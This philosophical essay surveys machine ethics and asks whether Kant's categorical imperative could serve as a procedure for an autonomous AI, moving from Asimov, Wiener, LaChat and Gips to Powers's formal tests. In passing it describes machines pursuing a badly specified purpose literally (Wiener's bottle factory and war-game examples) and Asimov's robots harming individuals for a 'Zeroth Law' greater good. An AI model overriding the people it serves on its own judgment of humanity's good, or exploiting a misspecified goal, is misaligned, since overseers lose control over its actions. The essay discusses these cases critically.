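# Whether rational moral principles can govern autonomous artificial agents

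## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Machine ethics is the branch of philosophy and computer science that studies how machines ought to behave, rather than how people ought to use them. One of its older questions is whether moral principles that can be stated and defended by reasoning could govern a machine that acts on its own. The usual test case is the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that morality rests on one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, and that this principle binds every rational being whatever it wants. If he was right, the questions are whether a sufficiently capable machine could apply the principle and whether the principle would then bind the machine too.

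Those are already two different questions, and the literature tends to run them together with a third:

1. Can anyone state a moral principle exactly enough for a machine to apply it?
2. Would a machine that applied it be a moral agent, with duties of its own and responsibility for what it does?
3. Should anyone build such a machine, or let it decide things?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A program could correctly sort actions into permitted and forbidden without having any duties itself. Someone might also think that a machine with real duties is possible but that making one would be a terrible idea. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether it should be allowed to. A robot may be competent to decide what a person should eat for her next meal, but she may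 still, with good reason, want to decide for herself. Moor also gives a case in favour of letting robots decide. He thought the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was so incompetent that a robot might one day distribute aid more efficiently and more fairly. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (2018), set aside whether a machine can be a moral agent or a legal person. They consider the pressing issue to be what kind of ethical decision-making machines can do.

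Some of the confusion comes from the term "artificial moral agent." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, some authors reserve it for entities with rights and responsibilities, while others borrow "agent" from software engineering, where rights and responsibilities never come up. The first, stronger usage may describe nothing that exists, and the weaker one risks calling a machine ethical when it does nothing that anyone would normally call having an ethics. The computer scientist Taylor Olson (2026) adopts the weaker usage in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. It is more useful here because it leaves open whether the machine is responsible for its actions. On this usage, an artificial moral agent is a machine that reasons about what it ought to do and guides its actions by the result.

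### Why Kant

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant insisted that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not only humans. He concluded that moral obligation must be based on reason alone, rather than on human nature or circumstances. Kant was not thinking of machines, but his argument does not exclude them merely for being machines. To be bound by moral obligation, a machine would have to be rational in his demanding sense. Everything in nature, he wrote, works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws, that is, on principles. A falling stone does not act on principles in this sense, because it follows the law of gravity without representing it.

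The other attraction is that Kant stated his principle as a test. Most attempts at machine ethics, as Olson describes them, start from a list of rules about acts, such as "do not harm". A machine with that rule will condemn a surgeon for cutting into a willing patient unless somebody has written in an exception, and other cases will need further exceptions. Rules about acts also leave out purposes, so they cannot distinguish a company that cuts its pollution out of duty from one that does it for publicity. Kant's test names no particular act and applies to acts together with their purposes, so it seems to avoid both problems.

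Kant presented the test as easy to use. Someone with no experience of the world, who can't foresee what might happen, need only ask whether he can will his principle as a universal law. Kant thought that working out what will make a person truly happy, by contrast, would take omniscience. This makes the test appealing to anyone who has to write a program. But in the same book he warns that moral laws require judgement, sharpened by experience, to tell which cases they apply to. Much of the later disputes concerns whether rules could ever replace that judgement.

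### The false promise, tested twice

Kant tested the maxim, the principle on which an agent acts. Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, give its form as "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". A maxim includes the agent's purpose, so repaying a debt to protect one's credit and repaying it because one owes it are the same act done on different maxims.

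An imperative is a command of reason to a will that might not follow it. Most imperatives are hypothetical, meaning they hold only for someone who has a certain end. Kant remarked that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are equally good as instructions, since each serves its purpose perfectly. A categorical imperative commands an act whatever ends the agent has. Kant held that there is only one: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. He hoped to derive all particular duties from it.

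Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a set date. Kant asks whether he may make the promise. Johnson and Cureton, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, lay out the test in four steps.

1. The man states his maxim: when I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, though I know I never will, in order to get the money.
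2. He recasts it as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money does the same as a matter of course.
3. He checks whether he can so much as conceive of acting on his maxim in that world. He cannot. Everybody would know what such promises were worth, and a would-be lender would laugh at them. His plan needs a practice of taking people at their word, and in the world he has imagined there is no such practice.
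4. Had the maxim survived, he would have had to consider whether he could rationally will to act on it in such a world.

A maxim that fails at the third step gives rise to what Kant called a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions to suit our inclinations. A maxim that fails only at the fourth step gives rise to an imperfect duty, which leaves some latitude about when to act and how much to do. Kant's example of a maxim that fails only at the fourth step is never helping anyone. We can conceive of a world in which people never help each other, but Kant argued that no one can consistently will it, because they may someday need help and would have willed away all hope of getting it.

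Under the universal-law test, the fault lies in the man's own will. He needs everyone else to go on treating promises as binding, but he makes an exception for himself. Kant's readers still disagree about exactly what sort of contradiction this is, and whether the promise becomes inconceivable or merely useless for getting money. The test does not depend on a forecast that one lie will lead to many and promising will collapse, though people often read it that way. One lie will not have that effect, and Kant did not suppose it would. He treated the question of whether the lie is prudent separately, and granted that it sometimes may be. Nor does the test depend on what the man would like other people to do, since "can will", as Olson points out, does not mean "want".

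Kant then applied a second formula, the formula of humanity, to the same case. It tells each of us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means the capacity to set ends and pursue them by reason, so the word does not restrict the formula to one species. The formula allows us to use people. In Johnson and Cureton's example, a passenger uses a taxi driver for transport, as he might use a horse, but he must use the driver in a way to which the driver could agree, for instance by paying the fare they settled on. The lender in Kant's example could agree to make a loan, or even a gift. But the borrower uses the lender's judgement against him by getting him to make a gift that he takes for a loan. The lender cannot agree to this, because the scheme works only as long as he does not know about it.

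Kant believed that the two formulas express one law and condemn the same acts, though his interpreters still disagree about the sense in which they are equivalent. A machine would need rather different abilities to apply each one. The universal-law test would require it to describe maxims and work out what happens to a plan once everyone adopts it. The formula of humanity would require it to represent other people's purposes, what they know, and what they could accept.

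Kant's theory is the standard example of a duty-based ethics, or deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on the principle behind it. Other deontologists differ from Kant. W. D. Ross, for example, recognised several duties, any of which can give way to a weightier one. Consequence-based theories judge the false promise by its results. In utilitarianism, the best known of them, the right act is the one that produces the greatest good overall, so the lie may be right if the lender is rich and the borrower's children are hungry. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character and from what makes a human life go well, and a virtue ethicist will ask what an honest person would do in the borrower's place. A programmer would need a check on principles for a duty-based theory, a forecast of outcomes and a measure of their value for a consequence-based one, and some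 artificial counterpart of a good upbringing for virtue ethics.

### Duty, and two kinds of autonomy

The tests so far concern which acts are permissible, but Kant also cared why people do them. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child, treats his customers honestly. But honesty is profitable in a busy trade, and if that is his reason, he acts, in Kant's terms, in conformity with duty and not *from* duty. Kant thought this distinction mattered because a motive unrelated to morality produces right acts only while circumstances happen to favour them. He added that no example can prove with certainty that someone acted from duty alone, since the real motive might have been a hidden fear of disgrace. If that is true of people, a machine's good behaviour could hardly prove that it acts from duty.

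Moor borrows Kant's wording when he hopes for robots that act "from" ethical principles and not merely according to them, but he means less by it. For Moor, it is enough that the machine uses the principles to make its decisions. Kant required respect for the law to be the motive, and it is far from obvious that a machine has motives at all.

Kant called a will autonomous when it follows a law it gives itself through reason, as it does when it acts from duty. A will is heteronomous when its law comes from somewhere else, such as a desire or the fear of punishment. Kant also counted obedience to God's commands as heteronomy, if the commands are supposed to be what makes acts right. "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" is heteronomous because it depends on wanting a good name. Johnson and Cureton compare an autonomous will to a state whose citizens, rather than an occupying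 power, make its laws. A will can give itself only laws that could hold for every rational being, so its laws must pass the universal-law test.

Engineers use the word "autonomous" differently. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Ulgen, 2017) describes fully autonomous technology as making its own decisions after humans have initially designed and programmed it. An autonomous weapon, for example, would track, select and attack targets without human intervention. This operational autonomy means acting without step-by-step human direction. It comes in degrees and does not depend on where the machine's standards come from.

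An agent can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A taxi driver who follows a passenger's instructions at every corner has almost no operational autonomy on that trip but loses no Kantian autonomy. A driverless car on the same route may need no instructions, but its makers or the traffic authorities chose every standard it drives by. A machine that learns is a harder case, since it may arrive at rules that nobody wrote. Ulgen likens such rules to Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which rest on subjective desires. The comparison is weak if machines have no desires, but it helps show that a rule can arise inside a machine without making the machine autonomous in Kant's sense. Kant counted action on hunger alone as heteronomous, even though hunger arises inside the person.

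### Kinds of ethical machine

What would count as an ethical machine, then? The classification that most writers start from is Moor's, and Moor distinguishes four kinds.

- An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right sum and checks that the money is there, without any general principle of honesty to consult.
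- An explicit ethical agent has general principles that it interprets to fit different situations, and it can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor's illustration came from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult built-in laws before they act.
- A full ethical agent also has the features we usually attribute to moral agents like ourselves, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). A normal adult human is the example.

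Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents. He thought implicit agents were not enough, and full agents were too ambitious a goal, at least for the time being. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield adds that the step from ethical-impact to implicit agents is small, the step from implicit to explicit agents is much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents is huge.

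The boundary between explicit and implicit agents is less sharp than the list suggests. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) wrote that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and that it may sometimes differ from an implicit agent only in degree. He was drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we predict a complicated system's behavior by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals, without deciding whether it really has them. This approach lets researchers investigate explicit agency, and Moor proposed doing so by asking the robot to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. However, a machine could pass this test without resolving whether it is really a moral agent.

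Designs also differ in where a machine's ethics comes from. In a top-down design, people give the machine moral principles and a method of applying them. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns moral conduct from cases or experience, as when a neural network is trained on them. This distinction does not match Moor's kinds of agent. The cash machine's limits are set from the top down, yet it is only an implicit agent. A program that extracted a general principle from many judged cases and then reasoned from it would be an explicit agent built from the bottom up.

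A machine that applies the categorical imperative because someone programmed it in has a top-down design, and Olson cites an argument that machine ethics needs a top-down element. A machine that learns only from examples learns what people do or approve of. Inferring what is right from this would be the fallacy of deriving an "ought" from an "is", so somebody has to supply a moral premise. This seems correct, but it does not help anyone choose the premise, and programmers who write down a bad principle will get a machine that applies it consistently.

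## How the question was posed between 1942 and 1991

The robots that Moor used to illustrate explicit ethical agents come from stories that Isaac Asimov began writing in 1940, at the age of twenty. He had grown tired of plots in which a robot destroys its creator. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, quotes him as insisting that his own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Engineers fit safeguards to dangerous machines, and Asimov gave his robots three. He first spelled them out in "Runaround", a story that appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942. In substance they are:

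1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

The ranking of the laws is meant to settle conflicts between them, but it fails to settle the one in "Runaround." Two men on Mercury send an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool, without telling it that the errand is urgent. The pool is dangerous, and the robot's makers have given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the weak order and the strong drive balance. The laws in the story therefore work less like a ranking than like forces of different strengths.

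### What is wrong with the three laws

A strict ranking of the laws would have got the robot to the selenium, but it would not help when the first law conflicts with itself. Suppose a robot sees a man about to stab a stranger and can stop him only by breaking his arm. Breaking his arm would injure a human being, and standing still would let one come to harm. The first law forbids both, and the other two laws cannot settle the conflict because the first overrides them.

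A programmer might add that the robot should choose the lesser harm. That rule gives the right answer here, but it would also have the robot break an innocent bystander's arm if that were the only way to save the stranger. If the programmer instead ranked not injuring people above protecting them, the robot would let the stabbing happen. The ethicist Michael LaChat, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), traced the problem to Asimov's combining two duties in one law: the duty not to harm (nonmaleficence) and the duty to do good (beneficence). Philosophers had long known that these can conflict. The duty to do good also has no obvious limit. LaChat asked whether every robot should go to Pakistan, if that is where it could help most, and how long a robot should spend calculating before it acts.

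Asimov kept testing the first law in later stories. As the University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* recounts, in "Escape!" the robot expert Susan Calvin has to weaken the law before a machine can design a faster-than-light ship, because the journey kills the pilots, though only temporarily. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that run the world's economy interpret the law as protecting humanity as a whole, not just individual people. Asimov later turned this into a "Zeroth Law" that can override the others, so a robot might harm someone for humanity's greater good. The Zeroth Law settles some conflicts for a robot, but somebody then has to decide what is good for humanity, and the person harmed loses the original law's protection.

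The other two laws have a different fault, which is that they can give a clear but bad answer even when they don't conflict. In a 2010 Scientific American article, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson took a case from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot has to obey, and it can't defend itself without hurting them.

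LaChat had objected to the law of obedience on similar grounds. If the robot were a person, the law would make it a slave, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids slavery. He also noticed the word "must" in the law of self-protection. We praise a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, but we would not have blamed him for holding back. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory: good, but beyond what duty requires. Asimov's laws leave no room for them, since a robot that could save someone by destroying itself would have to do it. LaChat was not sure this was a mistake. He wondered whether people should build self-sacrifice into robots, and then into their children.

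It was also unclear how to put the laws into a machine. A writer in Creative Computing (1983) described an imaginary robot made of a brain, a power supply and a cooling unit, then admitted to having no idea how to include the three laws. A program needs some way of recognising "harm", a word that a story can use without defining.

### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that it was not safe to assume, as Asimov's laws do, either that a robot's makers know what they want or that the robot will do it.

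Wiener's evidence came from a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs give numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely they can move, then pick the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games and look for the weights that best fit the games that were won. After ten to twenty hours of this, he reported, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The checkers program cast doubt on the common view that a machine can produce only what people put into it, because its programmer had supplied the list of factors but could not foresee the strategy.

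Wiener thought speed made the problem worse. He granted that people could perhaps understand any machine eventually, but it may finish its task long before they do, much as a driver may hit a wall before he has time to brake. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he found out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules while the country was destroyed.

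Wiener compared autonomous machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener advised people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time to be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

In Kant's terms, these machines all run on hypothetical imperatives, and nothing in them examines the end they serve. The bottle factory's program is a perfectly good set of instructions, just as the poisoner's was. Someone who thinks machines need moral principles could take this as an argument for a test that can reject a purpose or a plan. Wiener did not propose one. He wanted people to take care over the purpose and to understand the machine quickly enough to step in.

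Wiener also thought that the wish for an intelligent and obedient machine contradicted itself, because complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He compared the machine to a slave, whose owner wants him clever enough to help and docile enough to obey. A clever Greek slave, he argued, must often have ended up running the affairs of his duller Roman master. He objected to slavery here on the practical ground that it doesn't work. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes a related paper of the same year in which Wiener set the cruelty of slavery aside, since he did not suppose that anyone would feel responsible for a machine's welfare.

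### Philosophers take up robots

Most philosophers who wrote about robots in the 1960s were interested in minds. Michael Scriven suggested in 1960 that we might teach a robot English, teach it not to lie, and then ask it whether it was a person. The test works only if the robot is honest, so it assumes that part of the moral problem has already been solved. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1964 that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much sooner than people expected, although he was mainly using robots to think about human minds.

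Laszlo Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 1974. Harris describes the article as mainly concerned with whether robots could be moral agents. Versenyi wrote that whether to praise or blame robots, or give them rights and duties, is in principle the same sort of question as whether to service cars and supply them with what they need to run. Two years later, Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of the categorical imperative in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. But there was no steady discussion of the subject. As late as 1986, LaChat complained that philosophers and theologians had, with few exceptions, ignored artificial intelligence and left its ethics to people with little training in ethics.

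### LaChat on whether a machine could be moral

LaChat worked at a Methodist theological school in Ohio and came to the subject through a course on minds, machines and morals that he taught with a mathematician. Most of their students began by denying that anyone could build an artificial person, but as the course went on they came to doubt only that anyone would succeed. LaChat concluded that their initial denial had rested on a belief that the mind can exist without the brain, for which he saw no evidence. Much of his article is about whether trying to build an artificial person would wrong the being created, but in the last part he asks whether that being could be moral.

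The usual objection was that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, so it has no free will and cannot be moral. LaChat took free will to be something between stimulus and response that makes the response impossible to predict, even for someone who knows all the inputs. He pointed out that centuries of argument had failed to prove that people have it. Free will and determinism might even be two views of one thing, the first from inside the person who acts and the second from outside. If free will is real, he saw no reason why it could not be an emergent property, appearing only when a system becomes sufficiently complex and well organised. It might then arise in a machine, as it perhaps does in a growing child.

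This is a fair reply to anyone who says that a moral machine is impossible, though it gives no reason to think that any particular machine has free will. The definition also misses what Kant cared about, since a machine that chose by radioactive decay would be unpredictable in LaChat's sense without giving itself a law. LaChat knew that Kant meant something else by freedom, but he rejected Kant's version because he thought it belonged to a second, non-physical reality, and so depended on the same split between mind and matter that he had found in his students.

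Next he asked whether a machine without feelings could be a good moral judge. He borrowed a standard from the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer theory (1952) holds that an act is right if an ideal judge would approve of it. On LaChat's summary, such a judge

- knows all the relevant facts;
- can vividly imagine the feelings and circumstances of everyone involved;
- has no stake in the outcome;
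- is free from disturbing passions.

An unemotional machine looks promising on most of this list. It could store and retrieve more facts than a person can, and it would have no interests or passions to bias it. A human judge can fall short of impartiality just by shaking hands with only one side in the courtroom. LaChat doubted that the machine could imagine other people's feelings, which seems to require having feelings and perhaps even a body similar to theirs. He thought engineers might in principle reproduce this capacity too. But if they did so by giving the machine emotions, it would no longer be calm by default and would have to control its passions, as human judges do. His case for the machine's knowledge is also a little hasty, because a machine could store many facts without being able to tell which are relevant, which is much of a judge's job.

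LaChat described a project in which a programmer worked with one of the world's best medical diagnosticians. The doctor had thought his method was pure intuition, but after much prodding he was able to break it down into logical steps. If moral intuition can be broken down in the same way, a machine could follow the steps. LaChat preferred W. D. Ross's list of rules to Asimov's as a starting point. Ross's list covers keeping promises, telling the truth, making amends, justice, gratitude, doing good, not doing harm, and improving oneself. It is more complete than Asimov's, which allows robots to lie whenever the lie hurts nobody and nobody has ordered them to be truthful.

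Ross did not rank his duties, except to say that the duty not to harm is normally stricter than the duty to do good. For conflicts between duties, he relied on Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. In the case of the stabbing, Ross's one ranking counts against breaking the attacker's arm, and we have to perceive that it should give way. This accurately describes how people decide, but it doesn't help a programmer who has to write code for that perception. LaChat conceded that perhaps no hierarchy of principles could do justice to moral choice. He also thought that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might reject all moral programming and pick its own rules by trial and error. He did not see either possibility as a reason to give up.

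### Waldrop's call for a theory

Waldrop seems to have been the first to call the subject "machine ethics". His article appeared in *AI Magazine* in 1987, a year after LaChat's appeared there. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers mean them to, so people should think about those values explicitly. He suggested that people needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics".

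Waldrop thought such a machine might draw on the work of the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell, who had shown that a hierarchy of goals could steer a program's reasoning in some directions and away from others. Perhaps some of those goals could be ethical. Waldrop thought the hard part would be saying precisely what the ethical concepts should be, while LaChat suspected that a hierarchy might be the wrong form no matter which goals it contained. Waldrop still expected the work to be worthwhile, because explaining right and wrong to an entity that knows nothing about us would force us to find out what we think.

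### Gips compares the theories

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, the computer scientist James Gips (1991) asked which of the main ethical theories a robot could follow. He dismissed Asimov's three laws as "laws for slaves" and wanted robots that behave more like equals. He then examined each theory as a programmer would, asking what it requires.

A robot that judges acts by their consequences needs four things:

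1. a description of how things stand now;
2. a list of the actions open to it;
3. a forecast of how things would stand after each action;
4. a score for how good each of those outcomes would be.

Scoring the situation an action would produce is the only specifically ethical step, though predicting that situation is extremely difficult. Gips observed that most proposals score a situation by the same formula, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or well-being of person i and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. The robot adds up the weighted values and chooses the action with the highest total.

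The weights encode much of the moral theory, as an invented example shows. A robot is advising Ann on how to spend a free afternoon when her neighbours, Ben and Cara, are moving house. She can go swimming, help them all afternoon, or help for an hour and then swim. The columns under the three names give each person's well-being, and the last three give the totals. The weights in brackets are for Ann, Ben and Cara, in that order.

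| Action | Ann | Ben | Cara | Egoist (1, 0, 0) | Altruist (0, 1, 1) | Equal weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 7 | 0 | 0 | **7** | 0 | 7 |
| Help all afternoon | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | **9** | 9 |
| Help for an hour | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | **10** |

With the same facts and predictions, the recommended action changes with the weights. Equal weights are the utilitarian ideal, but Gips noted the common complaint that they can allow an unlucky few to be sacrificed for a higher total. One suggested remedy is to give more weight to people who are worse off. If Cara is badly off and her weight rises to 3, helping all afternoon wins by 17 to 16. At a weight of 2, the two ways of helping tie at 13, so choosing 3 over 2 needs a reason. Gips also asked who should get a weight at all, and his candidates included strangers, foetuses, whales and robots.

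He granted that this approach looks the most scientific, but thought it faced "a tremendous problem of measurement". The formula adds Ann's well-being to Ben's, so both must be on the same scale. Suppose Ann had reported the same feelings on a scale with twice as many points. Her 7 becomes 14 and her 3 becomes 6. With equal weights, swimming now scores 14, an hour's help 13 and a full afternoon's help 9, so the robot sends her swimming even though nobody's feelings have changed. Unless someone can say how many of Ann's points equal one of Ben's, the robot's advice will be arbitrary even if its arithmetic is exact.

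Gips saw more hope in theories that judge the act itself. He mentioned Kant's categorical imperative, but said only that it "might be tough to implement in a reasoning system". He preferred the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom or pleasure, deceiving and cheating, and require keeping promises, obeying the law and doing one's duty. These rules would appeal to a programmer because they name kinds of act, so a program could check a proposed action against the list. To apply Kant's test, the program would first have to work out the maxim behind the action.

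The advantage lasts until two rules conflict, as they do when keeping a promise would cause someone pain. Gert allowed a person to break a rule only when an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing the violation. Gips found this reasonable but, again, tough to implement. He could have made the objection stronger, because asking what a rational person could let everybody do is very close to asking Kant's question. A robot following the ten rules would still face the hard part of the categorical imperative when deciding on exceptions, which is where it would most need help. Gips came close to this point when he wondered whether all ten rules could be derived from Kant's principle.

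Gips's brief remarks on virtue ethics have held up well. Aristotle held that people become just by repeatedly doing just acts, rather than by learning a theory. Gips thought this fitted connectionism, the approach to AI that trains networks of simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons, rather than giving the machine explicit rules. Both rely on training and stress perception over abstract theory. He referred readers to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had written about moral knowledge in these terms in 1989. As with any bottom-up design, though, somebody has to supply the standard. In the passage of Aristotle that Gips quotes, lawmakers supply it, making citizens good by training them in good habits.

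Gips left open whether a robot that behaved ethically would *be* ethical or would also need free will. He was more interested in getting people to build something. He quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's view that a person doesn't really understand something until he can teach it to a computer, and he found that even book-length ethical theories are often too vague to program. The philosopher Peter Danielson was soon writing programs to test ideas about morality.

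### The programmer who knows the rules

Most of these writers pictured a person writing down moral principles and a machine reasoning from them in symbols. The person would know what the principles were because he or she had written them. Asimov's engineers work this way, as would anyone who programmed Waldrop's hierarchy of goals or Gert's ten rules. Even when Gips suggested learning from a saint, he imagined an engineer following Mother Teresa around, asking for her reasons and putting them into an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist.

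Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had emphasized, defended this picture. In a reply to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He was right that he had in some sense provided for everything the program did. But he had not chosen its final weights, which came from its record of games. If a machine learned the weights in Gips's formula the same way, its programmer would know the formula but would have to inspect the learned weights to find out how much Cara counted. If the machine were a trained neural network, it might not contain a number for this.

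## The view that a machine can apply the categorical imperative as a procedure

Gips thought Kant's principle might be hard to implement and moved on to other theories. The philosopher Thomas Powers was more hopeful in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), because he thought the structure of Kant's moral judgements suited a computer. On one formal interpretation of the universal-law test, a machine could check the maxim behind a possible action for consistency and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The procedure would produce the duties, so nobody would have to list them first.

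Powers developed the case in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006, republished 2011). He argued that a rule-based theory yields rules for action, and that rules are computationally tractable, meaning a program can apply them with a manageable amount of calculation. The argument looks strongest when compared with the theories Gips had examined, which had trouble measuring well-being or resolving conflicts between rules. A Kantian machine would run the same test on every maxim, including ones its makers never thought of, and could output the contradiction as the reason for rejecting a maxim.

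Powers also set a lower standard than Kant did. A machine that is ethical in itself, and not just a tool for its programmer's good intentions, needs something like practical reasoning. But Powers would have accepted a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and he suspected that a great many humans do no better. The objection that a computer lacks a will, or respect for the moral law, therefore doesn't refute his view. Sanwoolu has since argued similarly that an AI system can conform to Kantian principles without being a moral agent in Kant's sense. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) discusses the work of Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, who proposed programming machines with a version of Kant's ethics written in deontic logic.

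Whether this works depends on what the check consists of. Powers sketched three possibilities, which he called mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, pointed out that he gave no details of a formalisation or a program, and they considered the formalisation of Kant's first formula to be, in effect, still an open problem. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, and Olson have since produced formal systems that derive such verdicts.

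### Mere consistency

The simplest machine takes a maxim and a set of facts. It rewrites the maxim as a law that everyone follows, adds the facts, and tries to derive a contradiction. If it finds one, it marks the action as forbidden. Otherwise, it marks the action as permissible. It can then run the same test on omitting the action. If that leads to a contradiction, it marks the action as obligatory, because in standard deontic logic an act is obligatory exactly when omitting it is forbidden. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the first step as building a moral theory for individual maxims and mapping them onto these categories.

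Powers saw that such a test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that are obviously contradictory. Kant's false promise shows how serious the problem is. The universal version of the man's maxim is that everyone who needs money makes a promise to repay that he will not keep. That sentence is sad, but a logician will find nothing inconsistent in it. "I will open the door and leave it shut" does fail, though nobody needed Kant to rule it out. To get a contradiction out of the false promise, the machine needs more premises:

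1. Everyone who needs money makes a repayment promise that he will not keep.
2. Somebody needs money.
3. If everyone who needs money makes such promises, nobody accepts a repayment promise.
4. Nobody has made a repayment promise unless somebody has accepted it.

The first two lines imply that somebody makes a promise to repay, while the first, third and fourth imply that nobody does. Deleting any line removes the contradiction, and only the first line came from the maxim.

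Powers proposed adding subsidiary maxims and what he called "buttressing" rules, and lines 3 and 4 are the sort of rule that a false promise requires. They describe how lending works and contain no moral opinions, but somebody has to know which facts to include. The machine's verdicts also depend on the rules being accurate. If a careless programmer added that people always keep their promises, the machine would reject the man's maxim before universalising it, for a reason unrelated to Kant's.

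### What counts as a contradiction

The four lines above also assume that a contradiction means two statements that cannot both be true. Kant's readers do not agree on that. John Stuart Mill complained that Kant had found no contradiction at all in everyone's adopting outrageously immoral rules, only consequences that nobody would choose. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorts the interpretations that try to find one into three:

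- **Logical.** If everyone acted on the maxim, the action itself would become inconceivable.
- **Teleological.** The maxim conflicts with some natural purpose, or could not be a law in a system of nature whose purposes fit together.
- **Practical.** If everyone used the action for this purpose, it would no longer achieve the purpose, so the agent wills the defeat of his own plan.

The false promise fails on every reading. If everyone made false promises to repay, nobody could make a repayment promise any more, which is the logical contradiction. If promising exists so that people can rely on one another, a law of promising falsely works against that purpose. And the man would not get his money, because nobody would lend it.

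Killing for gain is a better test, because the readings give different results for it. Korsgaard borrows an example from the philosopher Dietrichson, who defends the logical reading, in which a woman resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. Korsgaard objects that this is not yet a proper maxim because it gives no reason for the killing. She changes it to killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. We can conceive without contradiction of a world in which every parent did this, though it would be horrible. The same is true of a world in which everyone who wants money kills for it.

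The difference is that promising is, in Korsgaard's terms, a conventional action, while killing is a natural one. Promising is a practice made up of rules that people generally acknowledge and follow, and it ceases to exist if everybody breaks them. Killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible however many people do it and for whatever reason. The logical reading has trouble with natural actions in general.

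Dietrichson's solution was to let the maxim pass at this stage and reject it at the next, which tests whether anyone could rationally will such a world. Korsgaard replies that this would make the duty not to murder an imperfect one, like the duty to help others. But the duty not to kill a child allows no latitude, and the law may rightly enforce it. A machine that classed the duty as imperfect might conclude that it need not always refrain from murder.

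The teleological reading can condemn killing for gain directly. In the version Olson describes, rational agents have happiness as a natural purpose, and universal murder contradicts it. But someone has to tell the machine which purposes are natural. Korsgaard insists that an interpretation of the test must not rely on a notion of rational willing that already has moral content, because Kant's later argument that morality is a requirement of reason would then be circular. Similarly, a programmer's list of natural purposes that is rich enough to forbid murder may turn out to be just a list of duties.

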